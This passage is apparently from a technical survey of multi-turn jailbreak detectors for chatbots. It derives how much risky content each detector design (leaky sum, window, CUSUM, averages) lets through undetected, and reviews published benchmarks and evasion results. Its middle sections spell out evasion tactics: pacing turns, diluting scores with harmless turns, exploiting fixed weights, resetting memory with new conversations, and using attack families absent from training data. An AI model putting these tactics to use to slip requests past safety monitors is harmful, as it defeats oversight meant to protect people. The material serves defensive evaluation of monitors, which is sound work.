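S(t) is at least S(t − 1) + s(t) − k, so each turn score s(t) is at most S(t) − S(t − 1) + k. Adding these limits over T turns cancels the intermediate values of S and leaves S(T) + kT, so the budget is h + kT. With h = 1, k = 0.15 and T = 20, the budget is 4.

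E. S. Page introduced CUSUM in 1954 in a paper on continuous inspection. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) describes it as a repeated version of a test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Wald's test collects evidence until there is enough to choose between two hypotheses. CUSUM restarts from zero whenever the evidence favours the normal state, so it can monitor a process indefinitely.

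In the standard version, each observation adds the logarithm of a ratio, its probability after the change divided by its probability in the normal state. This logarithm is negative on average while nothing is wrong, so it replaces the subtraction of k. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) recounts a proof that no other rule with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay. The proof assumes that the detector knows the probability distribution of the observations after the change.

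The table gives each budget for h = 1, together with the number of turns an attacker needs to pass a total of 3.

| Detector | Total stays below | 20 turns | 100 turns | Turns needed for a total of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | h | 1 | 1 | impossible |
| Leaky sum, a = 0.8 | h[1 + (1 − a)(T − 1)] | 4.8 | 20.8 | 12 |
| Leaky sum, a = 0.95 | h[1 + (1 − a)(T − 1)] | 1.95 | 5.95 | 42 |
| Window, w = 6 | h × T/w, rounded up | 4 | 17 | 19 |
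| CUSUM, k = 0.15 | h + kT | 4 | 16 | 14 |

### What the formulas mean for pacing

In every row except the plain sum, the budget grows with the number of turns, by (1 − a)h per turn for the leaky sum, h every w turns for the window, and k per turn for CUSUM. The growth stops only if a is 1, the window covers the whole conversation, or k is 0, and each of these settings makes the detector a plain sum. Any fixed rate of forgetting therefore lets a patient attacker pass any total. Slower forgetting makes the attacker take more turns. For example, a total of 3 takes 12 turns at a = 0.8 and 42 at a = 0.95.

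The best way to pace an attack depends on how the detector forgets. Suppose a leaky sum with a = 0.8 is just under its threshold of 1. Five turns that each score 0.2 can pass a total of 1.0, while four harmless turns followed by one risky turn can pass only 0.67. Steady pacing passes more because the sum leaks fastest when it is full, and waiting lets it empty. Against a six-turn window with the same threshold, well-spaced bursts work better. Over twenty turns, they can pass a total of 4, compared with 3.33 for equal turns.

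CUSUM lets about the same total score pass whether the attacker spreads it evenly or concentrates it in bursts. If S is just under 1, four harmless turns lower it to 0.4, and the next turn can then score 0.75 undetected, the same total as five turns of 0.15. Waiting reduces the total that can pass only once S has fallen to zero, which takes seven harmless turns. An attacker who knows the design but not the parameters can therefore already choose between steady low scores and bursts. With the exact parameters, the attacker can also calculate how high each turn can safely score.

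A separate filter on single messages hardly changes these totals. If it blocks any message that scores 0.7 or more, the leaky sum's budget with a = 0.8 falls from 4.8 to 4.74. The budgets for the window and CUSUM don't fall, because the attacker can split each large score over two turns or spread the total evenly.

### Dilution

A detector that averages scores over the whole conversation can still miss an attack, because harmless turns lower the average. If it raises an alarm when the unweighted average reaches m, the attacker has to keep the total score below m × T after T turns. Each turn, even a harmless one, raises that limit by m.

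An average stays below m exactly when the sum of all the differences s(t) − m is negative. That sum is a CUSUM with k = m, except that it has no floor at zero, so harmless turns can push it far below zero and offset later risky ones. Suppose m and k are both 0.15 and a conversation opens with twenty turns that score zero. The average then lets three turns in a row pass at the maximum score of 1, because after the third it is still only 3/23, or 0.13. A CUSUM with h = 1 prevents this dilution because its floor keeps it at zero until the first risky turn arrives, and the second sets off the alarm.

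Giving recent turns more weight reduces dilution without removing it. If the threshold is 0.4 and one turn scores 0.9, two harmless turns beforehand are enough to hide it under a plain average, since 0.9/3 is 0.3. With weights that rise from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the latest, as in the average that Corll examines, the score after two harmless turns is exactly 0.4, which still meets the threshold, so the attacker needs a third harmless turn.

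Exponentially weighted averages need particular care, because they look like leaky sums:

E(t) = a × E(t − 1) + (1 − a) × s(t)

This is a leaky sum multiplied by 1 − a. A threshold of m on E is therefore the same as a threshold of m/(1 − a) on R, and the earlier formula gives a budget of m × [1/(1 − a) + T − 1]. The budget now grows by m per turn whatever the decay factor, and a longer memory makes it larger. If no turn can score above 1, the budget for twenty turns with m = 0.15 is 3.6 for a = 0.8 and about 5.7 for a = 0.95. An operator therefore learns little from a decay factor of 0.95 without knowing whether the detector adds or averages scores.

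Control engineers use detectors closely related to all of these. The review *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) lists CUSUM, a moving-window detector and an exponentially weighted average among the standard methods for finding attacks on industrial equipment.

An attacker can dilute the match ratio in Peak + Accumulation in the same way. If the attacker uses patterns from one category with weight p and avoids the bonuses, the conversation score is p + 0.45r, where r is the share of turns that match. The score stays below 0.7 as long as r is below (0.7 − p)/0.45. The next table applies this to a twenty-turn conversation in which the harmless turns come first.

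| Categories used | r must stay below | Matching turns that pass | Total of turn scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, weight 0.5 | 44% | 8 | 4.0 |
| One, weight 0.4 | 67% | 13 | 5.2 |
| One, weight 0.3 | 89% | 17 | 5.1 |
| Two, weights 0.5 and 0.3 | 11% | 2 | 0.8 |

Using a second category adds a variety bonus of 0.15 to the score, which cuts the number of matching turns that can pass unnoticed from eight to two. An attacker who keeps to one category avoids the bonus.

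An attacker can also exploit fixed weights. If turn i has weight vᵢ, the conversation score is v₁s₁ + v₂s₂ + …, so risk adds least to the score in the turns with the lowest weight. In the opening example, the detector counted the first turn at half weight against a threshold of 1. A first turn with a score of 1 adds only 0.5, which leaves 0.5 for later turns and raises the undetected total from 1 to 1.5. The same applies to detectors that give different weights to different signals.

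### The price of a longer memory

These figures favor the slowest decay available, but slow decay can also flag harmless users. Suppose their messages add an average of 0.03 per turn. A leaky sum settles at the level where it loses as much per turn as it gains, which is 0.03/(1 − a). For a = 0.8 that is 0.15, far below a threshold of 1. For a = 0.98 it is 1.5, so a harmless conversation crosses the threshold at turn 55.

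In this example, keeping an average harmless user below the threshold indefinitely requires a decay factor a of at most 0.97, a window of at most 33 turns (34 turns at 0.03 add up to 1.02), or, for CUSUM, an allowance k of at least 0.03. Similarly, Murguia and Ruths prove that for sensor data, the CUSUM statistic stays bounded when there is no attack if the allowance is above the normal average.

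Each of these limits is an amount that the detector allows per turn, (1 − a)h, h/w or k, and it can't be lower than the average harmless score. An attacker whose messages score like a harmless user's can therefore continue forever. In practice the allowance has to be higher, because harmless users differ. A nurse who asks about overdoses all afternoon has a much higher average score than someone who asks about recipes, and the operator doesn't want to flag either.

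A fair comparison also has to adjust the threshold. Suppose harmless turn scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the operator sets the threshold three standard deviations of the leaky sum above the level where the sum settles. The sum's standard deviation is 0.1/√(1 − a²), which grows as the memory gets longer.

| Decay factor a | Harmless level | Threshold | Budget, 20 turns | Budget, 100 turns |
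|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 3.1 | 13.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.56 | 3.0 | 9.3 |
| 0.98 | 1.50 | 3.01 | 4.2 | 9.0 |

With a fixed threshold of 1, a = 0.95 cut the 20-turn budget by more than half compared with a = 0.8. When the threshold is raised to protect harmless users, this advantage almost disappears at 20 turns, and a = 0.98 is worse than either, but slower decay helps at 100 turns. The right length of memory therefore depends on how long conversations last, and an operator who copies a decay factor from another service may not benefit.

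The three-standard-deviation rule only roughly equalises false alarms, and the table favours long memories because it assumes that turns are independent. People stay on a topic in real conversations, so scores tend to rise and fall together, which makes a long sum vary more than it would if turns were independent.

The gain from long memory is larger with sensor data. Murguia and Ruths tuned CUSUM to give false alarms on 2% of readings from a simulated chemical reactor with three measurements, where CUSUM's input normally averages 3. An allowance of 6 needed a threshold of 4.1, and an allowance of 3.15 needed one of 12.3. Under the h + kT formula, an attacker can exceed the normal total over 20 readings by 64.1 with the larger allowance and 15.3 with the smaller one. The smaller allowance limits the attacker more from the third reading onwards.

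Operators set thresholds based on false alarms because they know neither the attacker nor the anomaly in advance, as *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems* (2021) explains. The fewer false alarms they tolerate, the more an attacker can do unnoticed. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) makes this point about CUSUM on power grids, where requiring a long time between false alarms raises the threshold and makes stealthy attacks more effective.

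### Window length and detection delay

When a detector adds up the scores in its window and compares the total with a fixed threshold h, a longer window lets it catch weaker steady attacks without slowing it down on stronger ones. The weakest steady attack it can catch scores h/w per turn, where w is the number of turns in the window. With a threshold of 1, an attack scoring 0.25 per turn is caught at the fourth turn whether the window holds six turns or twenty. An attack scoring 0.15 per turn adds up to only 0.9 over six turns, so a six-turn window never catches it, while a seven-turn window catches it at turn 7.

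A longer window delays detection if the detector divides by the full window length, or if the operator raises the threshold to offset the extra harmless traffic. With an average over w turns and a threshold of m, an attack that starts after a harmless opening and scores s per turn takes about mw/s turns to set off the alarm, so doubling the window doubles the delay.

The refusal signal S₃, which rises as a model refuses less often, can move before its window has filled with new replies, despite the minimum delay of w turns that Mishra and colleagues use when choosing the window. If a window of refusals gives way to compliant replies, the signal after j of them is

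S₃ = 6j(w − j) / [w(w² − 1)]

With a warning level of 0.2, for example, a six-turn window gives a warning at the second compliant reply, but a ten-turn window never does. The claimed minimum holds only if the operator makes the detector wait for a full window of replies after the change. Waiting that long would be a mistake for a sudden change, because the signal is back at zero by then (j = w).

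The formula also implies that S₃ peaks halfway through the window, at 0.40 for four turns, 0.26 for six and 0.15 for ten. The default warning level for S₃ is 0.35, so the signal can't trigger a warning by itself with the default window of six turns. If the level applies instead to the rescaled signal, which equals 0.5 when nothing is changing, the warning would be on all the time in a steady conversation.

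Short windows are noisier, which is a better reason to lengthen them. When a single stray refusal in an otherwise compliant conversation becomes the oldest entry in the window, it raises S₃ to 0.30 if the window is four turns long, 0.14 if it is six and 0.05 if it is ten. Mishra and colleagues suggest four to ten turns as a practical range, based on simulated signals rather than real conversations.

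### Stealthy attacks in control engineering

Engineers who protect power grids and chemical plants have studied this problem for longer. Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues wrote *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* after Stuxnet, a malicious program that attacked industrial equipment, showed that some parties have the means and motive for such attacks. An attacker who falsifies sensor readings can mislead the controller and push the plant away from its proper state. To catch this, a detector compares each reading with a prediction and accumulates the differences.

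The standard worst case is a zero-alarm attack, which keeps the detector's statistic at or below its threshold. In the version Murguia and Ruths construct for CUSUM, the attacker first adds enough false data to raise the statistic to the threshold, then adds exactly the allowance at every later step to hold it there. If the statistic starts at zero, the total over T steps is h + kT, the same as the budget derived above. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) describes the same sequence and recommends zero-alarm attacks as a design tool because operators can use them to estimate how much damage an attacker could do without triggering an alarm.

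Murguia and Ruths also calculate how the false readings affect the error in the controller's estimate of the plant's state. In a stable plant, the effect of the initial burst dies away exponentially. The long-run bound on the error depends only on the allowance b and is proportional to √b. For a detector that checks each reading separately against a threshold α, the bound is proportional to √α. In the reactor example, with both detectors set to 2% false alarms, α was 9.83 and b was 6, so the error bound was 1.28 times as large for the detector without memory.

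For a plant with two measurements and a low allowance, the paper gives a ratio of at least 2 for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, but its formula gives about 1.5 to 2.1. Memory does limit the attacker in this comparison, but by less than the paper suggests.

The effect of an initial burst fades in a reactor, which recovers from a single disturbance, but it lasts in a conversation because the attacker keeps any answer the model gives. Both terms of h + kT therefore matter in a chat, and in a short one the initial burst, h, can be the larger term.

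A person attacking a chatbot has another advantage over one attacking a plant. To carry out the first step exactly, the plant's attacker needs the current value of the CUSUM statistic. Murguia and Ruths regard this as a built-in security advantage of CUSUM, since the system doesn't transmit that value, and *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) repeats the point. A chatbot user can open a new conversation and, if the detector keeps no record across conversations, know that its memory is empty.

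The chatbot attacker can't control the turn scores exactly. The 2018 work on power grids describes a similar difficulty. Measurements there are partly random, so an attacker can control the CUSUM statistic only on average and has to aim below the real threshold. This safety margin reduces the attacker's budget more against some detectors than others. Aiming for 0.7 instead of 1 over twenty turns lowers the leaky-sum budget from 4.8 to 3.36, but the CUSUM budget only from 4 to 3.7, because k doesn't depend on the threshold.

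An attacker who can't see the conversation score would find CUSUM harder to stay under than a leaky sum, although the two budgets are similar. In a leaky sum, errors in guessing the scores fade along with old evidence, but in CUSUM they add up as long as the statistic stays above zero. If the error in each turn's guess has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the error in the conversation score levels off at about 0.17 for a leaky sum with a = 0.8, and reaches about 0.45 after twenty turns for CUSUM. Uncertainty about the threshold may also help the defender. Sandberg (2025) derives conditions under which switching thresholds at random reduces the damage from stealthy attacks on CUSUM.

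Ramtin and colleagues study an attacker who accepts eventual detection. The attacker knows γ, the required average time between false alarms, and changes the data less when γ is larger. Against an attack of fixed strength, CUSUM's average delay grows only with the logarithm of γ. Against this attacker, it can grow in proportion to γ, so the alarm comes about as late as a false alarm would have come anyway. The detector in the analysis is optimally tuned to the attack's strength, so bad settings can't explain the result.

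A very weak attack goes unnoticed for longer but does less harm per step. In *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025), Ramtin, Nain and Towsley define damage as the strength of the attack multiplied by the average delay, and find that its maximum grows with √γ, where γ is the average time between false alarms. At a strength of 1/√γ, with standard random noise, the delay is about 0.56γ and the damage about 0.56√γ, or about 56 for γ = 10,000 and 563 for γ = 1,000,000. An operator who demands a hundred times fewer false alarms therefore lets such an attacker do ten times as much damage.

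Few chats last for thousands of turns, so these growth rates have little relevance to a single conversation. They matter more for a monitor that follows one account for months.

### What a budget of turn scores leaves out

These budgets are all totals of turn scores, which don't measure harm. An attacker might get the one fact they were missing from a turn that scores 0.05, and get only refusals from ten turns that score 0.4. A budget of 4.8 is therefore more dangerous than one of 1.95 only if higher-scoring turns give the attacker more. Budgets also can't be compared between detectors that score the same messages differently. For example, doubling every turn score and the threshold doubles the budget without changing which conversations trigger an alarm.

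The analysis is least useful when the turn scores miss the attack, as in Peak + Accumulation's 0% recall on gradual escalation. Fragments that score zero don't use up any of the budget, so the attacker doesn't need to space them out.

The formulas also assume that the first alarm stops the attack. The CUSUM that Murguia and Ruths analyse resets to zero after each alarm, which makes sense in a factory where someone then repairs the machine. If an alarm in a chat only shows a warning and clears the score, the attacker can raise the score again, and every warning adds roughly another h to the total. THRD's permanent refusal avoids that, but has the drawback for harmless users described earlier.

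Pacing also has a drawback for the attacker, because each extra turn gives the model another chance to refuse. The formulas don't account for this. Getting a total of 3 past a leaky sum with a = 0.95 takes at least 42 turns. If the model refused 5% of the time, independently at each turn, only about 12% of 42-turn conversations would get through without a refusal, compared with 54% of 12-turn conversations.

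Spreading a request over many turns can also make it fail. Harmless turns between the risky ones can lead the model away from the subject, early answers may drop out of the model's context window, and fragments that score low enough to pass may be too vague to get a useful reply. An attacker can avoid some of these problems by assembling the pieces outside the conversation, but then has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together.

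## What happens when the conversations differ from those the detector was built on?

The budgets in the previous section assume an attacker who can choose every turn score. In most published tests, researchers instead reword the conversations, pad them with harmless turns or leave one kind of attack out of the training data, and then measure the detector's accuracy again. A large drop reveals a weakness an attacker could use, but a small one is harder to interpret because the researchers didn't search for the changes that would have lowered accuracy the most.

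### Random changes and deliberate ones

A leaky sum shows how much the search matters. Suppose the detector keeps 80% of its old total each turn, adds the new turn's score, and has an alarm threshold of 1. An attack of seven consecutive turns that each score 0.3 sets off the alarm on the fifth turn. Now suppose a tester flips a coin at each of the six gaps between these turns and inserts a harmless turn, which scores zero, on heads. Of the 64 equally likely arrangements, 36 never reach the threshold, so the measured recall would be about 44%. An attacker who knows the decay can use one of those 36 every time, which reduces recall to zero.

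Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, insert harmless requests at this same rate. They start with 582 harmful tasks for AI agents, each made up of three to thirteen requests that look harmless alone, and add a harmless request between each consecutive pair with a probability of one half. The tasks come from 2025 work by Yueh-Han and colleagues on lightweight sequential monitors, which reread the conversation as each message arrives and judge the requests as a whole. According to Pramod and colleagues, the 2025 work showed that mixing in random harmless subtasks made the attacks harder to recognise. An attacker who chose the subtasks and their positions would do at least as well as one who inserted them at random.

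Pramod and colleagues also measure when monitors raise the alarm. They define a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. For decomposition attacks, the median window is ten messages long. Monitors that judge the agent's actions had an AUROC of 0.95 on these attacks, but all 17 monitor configurations were poor at raising their first alarm inside the window. Ordinary recall counts an alarm raised after the window closes as a detection, even though it comes too late to prevent the harm.

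### A benchmark with harmless twins

Mishra and colleagues ran several tests of this kind on their Conversational Risk Accumulation framework, which tracks topic drift, disclosures and refusals. They built a benchmark for it, CRA-Bench, which pairs each of 600 attacks with a harmless conversation on the same kind of topic. Every conversation has eight user turns.

The attacks are split equally among three families. In fragmentation, the user splits a prohibited request into pieces. In conditioning, the user gradually weakens the model's refusals. In aggregation, the user collects harmless facts about a person until they amount to a profile. A program generated all the conversations by filling in templates.

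The main detector is CRA-Net, the small recurrent network that reads eight features per turn. Mishra and colleagues trained it on 720 conversations, chose a threshold that caught 90% of the attacks in another 240, and tested it on the last 240, where it had an AUROC of 0.993 and flagged 0.8% of the harmless twins. The weighted sum of the three signals had an AUROC of 0.598 and flagged two thirds of the twins.

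Aggregation attacks reduced the weighted sum's performance the most, and its AUROC on them was 0.159. The harmless conversations paired with these attacks ask about historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, while the attacks ask about fictional people. The name-extraction software recognised more names in the harmless conversations, which gave them higher disclosure scores than the attacks.

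GPT-4o mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, read the transcripts and reached an AUROC of 1.000 without any training on the benchmark. A model that reads the text can therefore recognise the attacks easily, so the benchmark mainly tests whether eight numbers per turn preserve enough of that text to detect them.

### New wording

A network can do well on template conversations by learning the templates. To check for this, Mishra and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for eight paraphrases of each of the 75 templates, which gave 675 versions including the originals, and generated the benchmark again with everything else unchanged. The most common user message appeared 200 times in the original benchmark and 36 times in the reworded one.

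| Detector | AUROC, original | AUROC, reworded | False-positive rate, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the signals | 0.598 | 0.569 | 72.5% |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 42.5% |
| CRA-Net without the length penalty | 0.881 | 0.931 | 24.2% |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.919 | 0.919 | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o mini on the full transcript | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% |

CRA-Net's AUROC fell by 0.164 on the reworded conversations. On fragmentation attacks it fell to 0.417, which is worse than chance. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the network had partly memorised templates. But they appear to have retrained it on the reworded conversations before testing it. If so, the drop shows that varied wording is harder to learn from, but it is little evidence of how an already trained detector would perform when users start phrasing things differently. A detector trained only on the original wording might do worse.

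CRA-Net DA is the variant that learns to keep the type of attack out of its hidden state. Mishra and colleagues recommend it because its overall AUROC stayed at 0.919. However, its AUROC on fragmentation rose from 0.534 to 0.735, while its AUROC on the other two attack families fell slightly.

The table also shows that CRA-Net trained without its length penalty ranked the reworded conversations better than CRA-Net DA did, a result the recommendation doesn't mention. The penalty discourages the detector from relying on conversation length, but all the conversations have the same length, so the penalty has no difference between attacks and twins to remove. Each variant was trained only once, so chance variation between training runs may explain part of these gaps.

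### Two attack families aimed at the drift signal

Mishra and colleagues then added two attack families to the reworded benchmark, bringing it to 2,000 conversations, and designed both to evade the drift signal. In persona priming, the user sets up a fictional character and makes the harmful request within that role, so the topic hardly changes. In context stuffing, the user places the harmful request between long harmless passages. These are the paper's closest tests to an attack by someone who knows the detector's design, though nobody adjusted the conversations to the detector's scores.

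The weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.268 on persona priming and 0.255 on context stuffing, so it usually ranked the harmless twin above the attack. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the pressure on the drift signal, but their figures don't support that explanation. The highest drift value in a conversation, used alone, had an AUROC of 0.653 on persona priming and 0.792 on context stuffing. Both are well below its 0.999 on fragmentation but still better than chance, so something else in the sum must have reversed the ranking.

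The disclosure record is the most likely cause, because it has the largest default weight. When Mishra and colleagues searched for better weights, the best combination put 95% of the weight on the refusal trend, 5% on disclosures and none on drift. These weights raised the AUROC across all five families from 0.523 to 0.784. For an attacker, the weakest part of a weighted sum may therefore not be the one its designers expected.

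CRA-Net did much better, scoring 0.864 on persona priming and 0.974 on context stuffing. But it had trained on examples of both, and it would have no such examples of a new kind of attack.

### Attack families missing from the training data

Mishra and colleagues measured how CRA-Net handles an unfamiliar attack by training it on all attack families but one, then testing it on the one left out. The next table gives its AUROC on the reworded benchmark.

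| Missing family | Trained on two families | Trained on four families |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | 0.161 | 0.339 |
| Conditioning | 0.914 | 1.000 |
| Aggregation | 0.076 | 0.418 |
| Persona priming | not tested | 0.745 |
| Context stuffing | not tested | 0.636 |

Conditioning is the exception because it shows up in the refusal trend, whatever the template. The network ranked most fragmentation and aggregation attacks below the harmless twins. With the original wording, its AUROC on unseen aggregation attacks was 0.000, meaning that every twin scored higher than every attack. Reversing the score would fix detection of aggregation attacks but ruin detection of conditioning attacks, so an operator would have to know in advance which kind of attack was coming.

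Training on four families instead of two raised the average from 0.384 to 0.628. CRA-Net DA did slightly better with four (0.647) and worse with two (0.259). Mishra and colleagues therefore don't claim that either network works across families. Using a kind of attack that the training data lacks takes less effort than the calculations in the previous section, because the attacker doesn't need to know about decay, windows or thresholds.

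### Good ranking with the wrong threshold

Mishra and colleagues also tested CRA-Net on 750 escalating attacks from CoSafe, which they describe as human-written, and 222 harmless conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats that users shared. All of these have three user turns. The ordinary CRA-Net, trained only on CRA-Bench, still had an AUROC of 0.919 (the DA variant reached 0.929). However, it caught only 20.7% of the attacks, or about 155 of 750, at the threshold they had set on CRA-Bench. It flagged 1.8% of the harmless conversations.

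The two results are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every attack scored 0.4 and every harmless conversation 0.2, the AUROC would be 1.0, but a threshold of 0.6 would catch no attacks. CRA-Net gave most CoSafe attacks higher scores than the harmless conversations, but those scores were too low to reach a threshold that suited CRA-Bench. Lowering the threshold until it caught 90% of the attacks would also have flagged 16.2% of the harmless conversations.

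Conversation length may be part of the reason. CRA-Net's training puts more weight on later turns, so the network may have learned to raise its score late in an eight-turn conversation, but the CoSafe attacks end after three turns. The AUROC may also overstate how well CRA-Net detects harm, because the attacks and the harmless conversations come from different collections, and CRA-Net can use differences between them that have nothing to do with harm, such as the length of the replies.

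An operator who installed CRA-Net with its preset threshold would therefore have missed about four in five of these attacks, even if no attacker had adapted to it. Mishra and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on ordinary conversations instead. With the thresholds from the five-family benchmark, CRA-Net flagged 80% of ShareGPT conversations and CRA-Net DA flagged all of them. After the researchers reset the thresholds to allow at most 1% false positives on 1,000 ShareGPT conversations, CRA-Net caught 64% of the attacks in CRA-Bench and CRA-Net DA caught all of them.

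The 100% is the paper's headline result, but it conflicts with another number in the same table. On the same test conversations, CRA-Net DA has a recall of 90% at a threshold of 0.476 and 100% at 0.492, yet raising a threshold can't catch more attacks. Perhaps the 90% is a target and not a measurement. Even then, raising the threshold by just 0.016 takes the detector from flagging every ShareGPT conversation to flagging none, so a small change in how people chat could bring the false alarms back.

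### Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard

The researchers ran two small guard models on the full transcripts of the same conversations. The one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.996 on the five-family CRA-Bench but only 0.695 on the CoSafe and ShareGPT conversations. Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, had 0.992 on CRA-Bench and 0.997 on the other set, better than either version of CRA-Net. Near-perfect results on the synthetic benchmark therefore didn't predict which guard model would do well on other conversations.

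But Mishra and colleagues also report that Qwen3Guard had to flag 100% of the harmless ShareGPT conversations to catch 90% of the CoSafe attacks, which can't be right if its AUROC is 0.997. More than 10% of the attacks would have to score no higher than the lowest-scoring harmless conversation. Those attacks could at best tie with a harmless conversation, and a tie counts as half a win, so the AUROC would be below 0.95. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Llama Guard 3 also had to flag 100%, which is possible with its AUROC of 0.695.

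The error may well come from how the researchers set the threshold. If so, Qwen3Guard is as good on this set as its AUROC implies. It did much worse in the DeepContext test described earlier.

### Evasion tests without results

Mishra and colleagues describe three further changes to the CRA-Bench attacks: inserting harmless turns between the fragments, paraphrasing messages so that the measured topic shifts less, and breaking up names in the assistant's replies so that the disclosure record misses them. They planned to report how much each change lowered the conversation score and delayed detection. The paper contains no such figures, although it lists these evasion tests among the evidence for its main claims.

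The missing results matter because the inserted turns are the framework's only direct test of dilution. The changes to names would need careful interpretation in any case, because a real attacker controls the assistant's wording only indirectly. In their discussion, Mishra and colleagues treat an attacker who keeps all three signals low at once as an open problem.

The paper is a preprint, and its text and tables disagree in several places. According to the text, CRA-Net DA flagged no ShareGPT conversations at the original benchmark's threshold, but the table gives 60%. For CRA-Net, the text gives 11.6% and the table gives 0%. When CRA-Net DA was trained on two families, the text gives its average on the missing ones as 0.387, but the three results behind that figure average 0.259. Discrepancies of this size are too small to explain the failures on unfamiliar families, but the false-positive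 rates need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

### Real harmless conversations instead of synthetic ones

The harmless conversations in a test can affect the results as much as the attacks do. Sheta and colleagues first tested their gradient-based detector with 183 harmless conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written on subjects such as cooking and travel. Using windows of three messages, the detector distinguished these from human-written jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with the 0.76 given earlier for real conversations from WildChat.

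The threshold did worse than the ranking. The threshold that worked best on synthetic conversations flagged 8.7% of them but 90.9% of the real ones. Even the strongest version of the detector, which scores each message alone, caught only 50.8% of the attacks when Sheta and colleagues let it flag 10% of the real conversations.

Two features of the test sets exaggerate the gap somewhat. Most of the synthetic conversations were only two turns long, while the researchers chose WildChat conversations to match the attacks in length. A manual check also found jailbreak templates in some of the supposedly harmless WildChat conversations, so some apparent false alarms may be correct detections. Sheta and colleagues kept those conversations because an operator's real traffic contains them too.

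They then switched to an automated version of Crescendo, the gradual method on which Corll's pattern matching had a recall of zero. It got harmful answers for 149 of 200 objectives. On those 149 conversations, the detector's AUROC was 0.50 for single messages and 0.31 for windows of three. The larger, eight-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.45 on the human-written attacks and 0.15 on Crescendo with windows of three.

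Both detectors saw only the user's messages. This puts Llama Guard at a disadvantage, because it can normally judge the model's replies too. In a successful Crescendo attack, the user writes in neutral, formal language, and the harmful material appears in the model's replies. Many WildChat users write about emotional or sensitive subjects, so their messages can look more dangerous than the attacker's.

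Crescendo used no information about the detector, so its success is a by-product of how it works. Sheta and colleagues point out that an attacker who knew what the detector compares conversations against could, in principle, steer a conversation away from it, but they make no claim about such an attacker. Their results are best read as an upper limit on the detector's performance against one.

None of three attempted repairs did better than the unmodified detector with windows of three. The repairs included subtracting the effect of the surrounding context and building the comparison from multi-turn attacks.

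### Complete prompts replayed turn by turn

In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) set a detector's threshold on complete prompts, then test it on the same requests spread over several turns. The detector turns a text into an embedding and compares it with prototypes, the centres of clusters of harmful and harmless examples. A text closer to a harmful prototype gets a higher score.

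The test set has 568 attacks that spread a disguised request over several messages, and 328 harmless conversations. On complete prompts, the detector missed 9.9% of the attacks and flagged 11.0% of the harmless examples. For the multi-turn version, Qiu and Li replayed each conversation as a fixed script and counted it as flagged if any turn reached the threshold.

| Input at each turn | Missed attacks | False-positive rate |
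|---|---|---|
| Current message only | 6.34% | 51.22% |
| All user messages so far | 4.23% | 21.95% |

Memory more than halved false alarms and reduced missed attacks. But even with memory, the false-positive rate was twice as high as on complete prompts. A conversation gives the detector several chances to raise a false alarm, and its first messages are fragments, which were not used to set the threshold.

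With the full history, the detector wrongly flagged 45% of the 160 conversations that used harmful vocabulary for a harmless purpose, but none of the 168 entirely harmless ones. Without history, it flagged 75% of the first group and 28.6% of the second. An ordinary classifier that used the same embeddings flagged every conversation in the test, with or without history.

The size of the improvement depends on how long training lasted. After the first phase of training, the prototype detector also flagged every harmless conversation, with or without history. Over five further rounds, its false-positive rate with history was 27%, 18%, 24%, 38% and 22%, always lower than with the current message alone. But history increased missed attacks in two of the five rounds. In the fourth round, the classifier was more accurate than the prototype detector. Each round had its own threshold, so these swings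 again show that thresholds set on complete prompts carry over poorly to conversations.

Conversation history helped Qiu and Li's detector but hurt the gradient-based one, at least with Llama 3.1 8B. The difference probably comes from what each detector was built on. Qiu and Li's prototypes represent complete requests, and an accumulated history resembles a complete request more than any single fragment does. The gradient-based detector looks for traces of short unsafe prompts, which are harder to find when more history adds unrelated text. An attacker who knows which kind of detector is in use can exploit this by sending fragments to a detector that needs the whole request, or by adding unrelated text for one that looks for traces of short unsafe prompts.

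## What have attackers who knew the defence achieved in published tests?

Attackers who adapt to a defence have broken most of the published defences they tried, often after the designers had reported almost no successful attacks. But no published test seems to target the decay, window or weighting of a conversation-aware jailbreak detector. The closest precedents are attacks on detectors that keep a record of the images submitted to an image classifier.

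### Detectors that remember pictures

An image classifier gives each picture a label, such as "dog". An adversarial example is a picture altered too slightly for most people to notice, but in a way that makes the classifier give the wrong label. An attacker who can only submit pictures and read the labels must find those changes by trial and error, which often takes hundreds or thousands of nearly identical pictures. Each picture may look harmless on its own, but ordinary users rarely submit long series of near-copies.

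Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector that looks for such a series. It converts each picture into a list of numbers, stores the list in a history for the user's account, and calculates

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

for each new picture. The values d₁ to dₖ are the distances between the new picture and the k most similar ones in the history, with k = 50. A small D means that the user is sending near-copies. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at a level that would flag 0.1% of a collection of ordinary pictures. After an alarm, the operator bans the account, perhaps after a random delay so that the attacker can't tell which picture caused the alarm. The operator can also clear the account's history. Chen and colleagues designed an attack that disguises the similarity between pictures, and reported that their detector held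 up against it.

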